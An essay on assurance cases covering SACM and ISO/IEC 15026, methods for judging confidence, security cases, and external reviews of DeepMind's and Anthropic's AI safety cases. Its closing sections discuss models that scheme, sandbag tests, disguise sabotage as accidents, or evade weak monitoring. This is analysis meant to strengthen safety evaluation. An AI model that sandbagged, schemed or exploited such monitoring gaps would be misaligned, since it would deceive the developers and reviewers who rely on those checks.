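There is little published evidence that industry uses SACM. The main survey, de la Vara's *Current and Necessary Insights into SACM* (2014), reviewed 28 publications that had analysed, implemented or discussed it. Fifteen only mentioned that SACM might relate to their own work, or that a possible relationship could be studied. Twenty-two concerned safety, and people connected with a single European research project had contributed to 12 of those. The specification contained two small examples, and de la Vara found only one realistic, fairly detailed example elsewhere. Several tools reportedly offered some support, but apparently for older versions, and it was unclear how much of the standard they covered. De la Vara could not establish whether industry was interested in SACM.

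That review covered version 1.0, so its criticisms of particular classes may no longer apply. But five years later, Wei and colleagues still found that nobody had sufficiently explained how to use SACM, and that existing cases could not be converted to it. They supplied SACM-compliant metamodels for GSN and CAE, and transformations from both to SACM. Their work makes conversion more practical, but it does not show that companies convert their cases.

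Version 2.0 also lacked a visual notation (Selviandro, 2021, *Metamodel-Driven Development of an Assurance Case Notation*), so engineers who were used to GSN diagrams had little reason to switch. Version 2.3 includes a visual notation. OMG lists the defence company Northrop Grumman and the modelling-tool company Sparx Systems among the contributors, so there is some industrial interest. But there appears to be no survey from 2025 or 2026 that measures how many organisations exchange or review real cases in SACM.

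### What conformance covers

Conformance to SACM applies to software. OMG requires a conforming tool to import and export files that match the metamodel, in an XML-based format called XMI. The conformance requirements don't cover the quality of an argument.

A program could still use the format to list every claim marked "needsSupport", find all the conclusions that depend on C3, or identify the claims to review after a correction to the log. It could also reject an AssertedEvidence link whose source is not an ArtifactReference, since the text of version 2.3 forbids this. The machine-readable files have lagged behind the text on this rule. Wheeler found that a UML profile from May 2022, before the final version, did not contain the constraint.

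A conforming tool would still load a file with other faults. The definition of AssertedInference does not prohibit circular reasoning, so C1 could support C2 while C2 supports C1. The manufacturer could also delete the whole argument and declare C1 "axiomatic", or replace the test log with a sales brochure and leave every link in place. A reviewer would have to open the brochure to discover the problem.

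## What a case in the required form does and does not show

ISO/IEC 15026-2 would not rule out the sales brochure either, because neither edition (ISO 2011; ISO 2022) sets requirements for the quality of a case's contents. Yet clause 3.1.1 of the 2022 edition defines an assurance case as an artefact that provides "a convincing and sound argument" for a claim. According to a note to the definition, an argument is valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. Soundness is a demanding test of quality, so the definition seems to set a quality requirement, despite the statement in the introduction that the standard sets none.

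### One false premise

Suppose a wiring fault stopped the memory-board manufacturer's logger from recording failures, and 40 of the 3,000 boards did fail. The premise that no board failed is then false. The document still has the three required fields, and every chain of premises ends in an evidence item. Clause 5.2 defines an assurance case by those fields, so the document is an assurance case under that clause, though a bad one. Under clause 3.1.1 it is not an assurance case, because its argument is unsound.

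The first reading, which treats soundness as the aim of an assurance case and not as a condition for being one, fits the rest of the standard better. A note to clause 5.2 describes an assurance case with a placeholder argument as "incomplete", although an argument with a missing step cannot be sound. Under clause 4.1, users can assess whether the top-level claim is true, which would be pointless if every assurance case had a true top-level claim by definition. The second reading also has the odd result that a regulator could never reject an assurance case for a false premise, because a submission with a false premise would not be an assurance case.

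The 2025 edition of Part 1 adds a second term. It defines an "assurance argument" as convincing and valid, and an "assurance case" as convincing and sound. The manufacturer would have the first but not the second. The distinction is useful because a reviewer can often check validity from the document alone, whereas soundness depends on facts such as the state of the logger. But the odd result remains, because whether something counts as an assurance case still depends on facts that perhaps nobody knows. Stroud presents the new vocabulary, but later in the same slides he uses a definition of an assurance case that requires only a "convincing and valid" argument.

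Even validity is harder to achieve than it looks. A perfect log does not guarantee the manufacturer's claim that the failure rate is below the limit, because worse boards can pass the test by luck. If the claim is instead stated with 95% confidence, it does follow from its premises, because it allows for that luck. Writers can often make an argument valid by including the uncertainty in the claim in this way, but they cannot do so with a doubt about the wiring, because that doubt is about whether a premise is true.

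### Uncertain evidence in a sound argument

Clause 4.1 of the 2022 edition calls for an argument that establishes its claims only to specified levels of confidence. It lists some sources of uncertainty, including the relevance of the context and the trustworthiness of the evidence. It gives no method for judging how much confidence a case deserves, though researchers have proposed several.

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, treats evidence and reasoning differently. An assessor weighs the evidence for each of the lowest claims and accepts the claim as a premise if the weight passes a threshold. Above that level the assessor applies ordinary logic. One way to weigh evidence E for a claim C is to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

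P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Suppose an empty log has a probability of 0.98 if no board failed and 0.02 if some did. The ratio of the two is 49, which might be enough. If nobody has checked the logger's wiring, the second probability might be 0.5, and the ratio falls to about 2. The engineers would then have to inspect the wiring before using the log as a premise.

The objection is that a threshold discards whatever doubt remains. If a case needs 20 independent premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising each premise to 99.9% raises this to 98%, but engineers seldom have evidence that precise. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried weighing evidence this way. They found the probabilities so subjective, and the items of evidence so interdependent,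 that they reported verbal grades instead of numbers. The two reviewers who did this thought the exercise was worthwhile but its outputs were of little direct use.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein avoid such probabilities in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), where confidence depends on the share of identified doubts the writer has eliminated. For the memory board, the doubts might be that boards start to fail in their second year, that the logger missed failures, and that all the boards came from one batch. Inspecting the wiring and checking production records would eliminate two of the three. The method shows engineers what to do next, but the score depends on who drew up the list. A careless writer who thinks of one doubt and eliminates it scores higher than a careful one who eliminates nine out of ten, and the score does not show whether the tenth doubt is trivial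 or fatal to the case.

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 draws on both ideas. Stroud summarises its goal as "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt or new evidence could change the decision. Writers build arguments from five kinds of step, each of which needs a side-condition that makes the premises sufficient for the conclusion. For instance, a writer who divides a board's failures into those of chips, solder joints and connectors must also show that the list is complete. Reviewers then search for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim, argument or piece of evidence if true. Each defeater can have its own supporting or refuting argument, which SACM can store as a counter-argument.

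However, nobody can know that they have reached indefeasible confidence. A search for defeaters ends when the reviewers run out of time or ideas, and they may never think of the wiring. Outside reviewers make the search less dependent on the writer's imagination, but their reviews take a lot of work. Barrett and colleagues needed six people for about a day a week over three months to complete one round of review on one published case.

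### Security as a test

A reliability case can draw a good deal of support from uneventful operation. Rushby (2016), in *Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments*, combines confidence that a system has no faults with a modest record of failure-free use. In a simple version, let p be the probability that the system has no faults, and let f be the chance that a faulty system fails on any one use. The probability of n uses without a failure is then

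p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ.

Because the first term does not shrink as n grows, well-founded confidence that the system has no faults can support a claim about a long future. Each successful use also makes a hidden fault less plausible, since the second term shrinks.

Deliberate attack undermines this reasoning, because f no longer depends on the system alone. Suppose the memory board has a maintenance port that accepts software from anyone. If nobody used the port during the test, the log would be just as likely with the flaw as without it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the failure-free years are no evidence either way. Once an attacker discovers the port, f rises towards 1. The same attack works on every board, so the failures are no longer independent.

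The standard's vocabulary extends to security more easily than the evidence does. Part 1 defines an attack as a malicious action that could cause a fault, an error or an adverse consequence, and it treats a threat as one example of a "dangerous condition", alongside the hazardous situations considered in safety. A writer can therefore build a security case with the same terms as a safety case. But a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in, covers only what those testers knew how to try at the time. A premise such as "no known technique defeats this password check" can later become false even if the board has not changed, and an argument that was sound may then become unsound.

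In *Security Assurance Cases* (2011), Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly of the University of York regard such differences between safety and security as real but manageable. That seems right if the claim is narrow enough. The manufacturer could claim, for example, that for the next twelve months nobody who lacks both physical access and the company's signing key can replace the board's software. This claim specifies who the attacker is and when it expires, and engineers can support the claim by analysing the design rather than relying on years of operation without incident. Clause 4.1 of the 2022 edition calls for maintenance when a system's environment changes, and new attack techniques are such a change.

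Incomplete lists of hazards or threats remain a problem, especially for security. An overlooked hazard causes harm only if the circumstances happen to arise, whereas an attacker searches for what the engineers missed. A security case therefore needs more frequent review than a comparable safety case, and a period without incidents should reassure its owner less.

### Whether cases improve decisions

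These costs would be easier to accept if there were good evidence that assurance cases lead to better decisions. Habli and colleagues' complaint about the lack of serious research on the value of safety cases applies at least as strongly to security cases. In their systematic review, *Security assurance cases* (2021), Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato compared 51 papers. Many of the papers explained why such cases matter and where people might use them. They offered much less practical help with building and maintaining a case, and the methods they proposed had not been properly validated. This lack of validation does not show that the methods fail.

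In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (2024), a field study of British health care, Liberati and colleagues analysed 143 interviews and 13 safety cases that clinical teams had written as part of an improvement programme. Writing the cases helped the teams notice hazards, including some previously hidden, but it took scarce skill and time. Front-line staff, and even hospital boards, lacked the power to fix some of the hazards. Senior managers then had to choose between addressing these predicted risks and addressing problems that had already harmed patients. Interviews and documents cannot establish whether writing the cases made patients safer.

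No controlled study appears to have compared the outcomes of approvals based on assurance cases with those of approvals based on the same evidence in another form. In a modest experiment, researchers could plant known faults in a body of evidence, give one group of assessors a structured argument and another an ordinary report, and count the faults each group found.

### DeepMind's case and its reviewers

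Advanced AI presents some of the same difficulties as security. Its developers also have no detailed design to argue from, because they train a model's behaviour instead of specifying it line by line. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that developers often cannot justify an unqualified top claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable risk".

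Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, the claim is that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. The argument has two main premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most capable humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
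- The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The approach is attractive because DeepMind does not have to prove anything about the model's aims, which would be much harder. For the first premise, DeepMind cites expert opinion and compares the model to an employee. It argues that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The evidence for the second premise is the model's performance on test tasks.

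That comparison is the weakest assumption. Barrett and colleagues address this weakness by citing two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary controls, without any stealth.

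The CrowdStrike example is persuasive because a model that made such a change on purpose could pass it off as a mistake. Knight Capital is a weaker example because the reviewers set their own threshold for severe harm at $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and the company lost less than $500 million. Still, the CrowdStrike example is enough to damage the premise.

The reviewers also doubted the evidence for the second premise. They judged that the tests moderately confirmed that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it would lack the tested abilities in real use. The tests covered only the language model, one of eleven components in the reviewers' reconstruction of the system. The others included memory, access to tools and the people in charge. DeepMind had also not ruled out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below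 its ability.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. They applied the standards of a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used the case for one. Bloomfield, who helped to create Assurance 2.0, co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent test of that method. The reviewers had noticed many of the main problems on a first, unstructured reading. The later analysis worked out those doubts in detail, but it is hard to tell how much it added to what experienced readers would have found anyway.

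### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers several kinds of catastrophic risk. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a forum post about the report, the misalignment argument is the most formal part. Its overall claim is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Eight numbered claims support this, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

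Most of these claims are matters of degree, so the argument works differently from DeepMind's. Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" in its claim about unnoticed misalignment with four weaker findings, two of them "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". They concern experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the current models, and direct assessments of their alignment. Together, four modest reasons can give strong support if they are reasonably independent, but much less if a single blind spot could affect several of them, for instance if the tests that cleared the earlier models would miss the same problem in the current ones. Another of the eight claims is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which raises the problem of completeness that Weinstock and colleagues met with their list of clock errors.

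In October 2026 the AI evaluation organisation METR published an outside assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

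The weakest assumption is that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a serious problem if there had been one. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the methods would detect a higher level of risk. A reviewer can accept a conclusion and still reject much of the argument for it, and this matters for later models. If the risk is low because the current models cannot do enough damage, the reassurance weakens as models become more capable, whereas evidence of good alignment might have applied to later models too.

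METR has drawn similar distinctions about the risk that AI will automate research and development. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much greater access to private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It added that those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

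### What the standard would have added

Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic appears to have used ISO/IEC 15026-2. Barrett and colleagues use CAE and Assurance 2.0 to assess DeepMind's case, and cite the car-safety standard ISO 26262 but not the 15026 series. Anthropic's outline has numbered claims but does not appear to include the mapping to the standard's structure that the 2022 edition requires.

The standard would have helped with some of the faults. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", and "internal deployment" could have meant use within DeepMind or across Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The 2011 edition requires limits and conditions in every claim, so a writer following it would have had to clarify both terms. Nothing in either edition would expose a sandbagging model or a test that fails to detect misalignment.

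Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, look for better methods in established safety engineering and work through a case on deceptive models and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Stroud's slides refer to the DeepMind review and a 2026 report for the UK's nuclear regulator, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, which Adelard helped to prepare. In British nuclear practice, the justification for complex technology has two parts. The manufacturer shows that it followed good practice, and other people then check the product by different methods.

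Barrett and colleagues similarly argue that, for AI developers, tests of a model are not enough without evidence about the organisation and processes that produced it. Both halves of the nuclear approach are hard to apply to AI. Stroud asks what would count as good practice in building such a system, and whether independent checks can go beyond testing it from the outside. Any answer will also need regular revision. *The Past Shapes the Future* (2026), IFIP WG 10.4's summary of the dependability researchers' meeting at which Stroud spoke, calls for assurance cases that remain valid as systems change.
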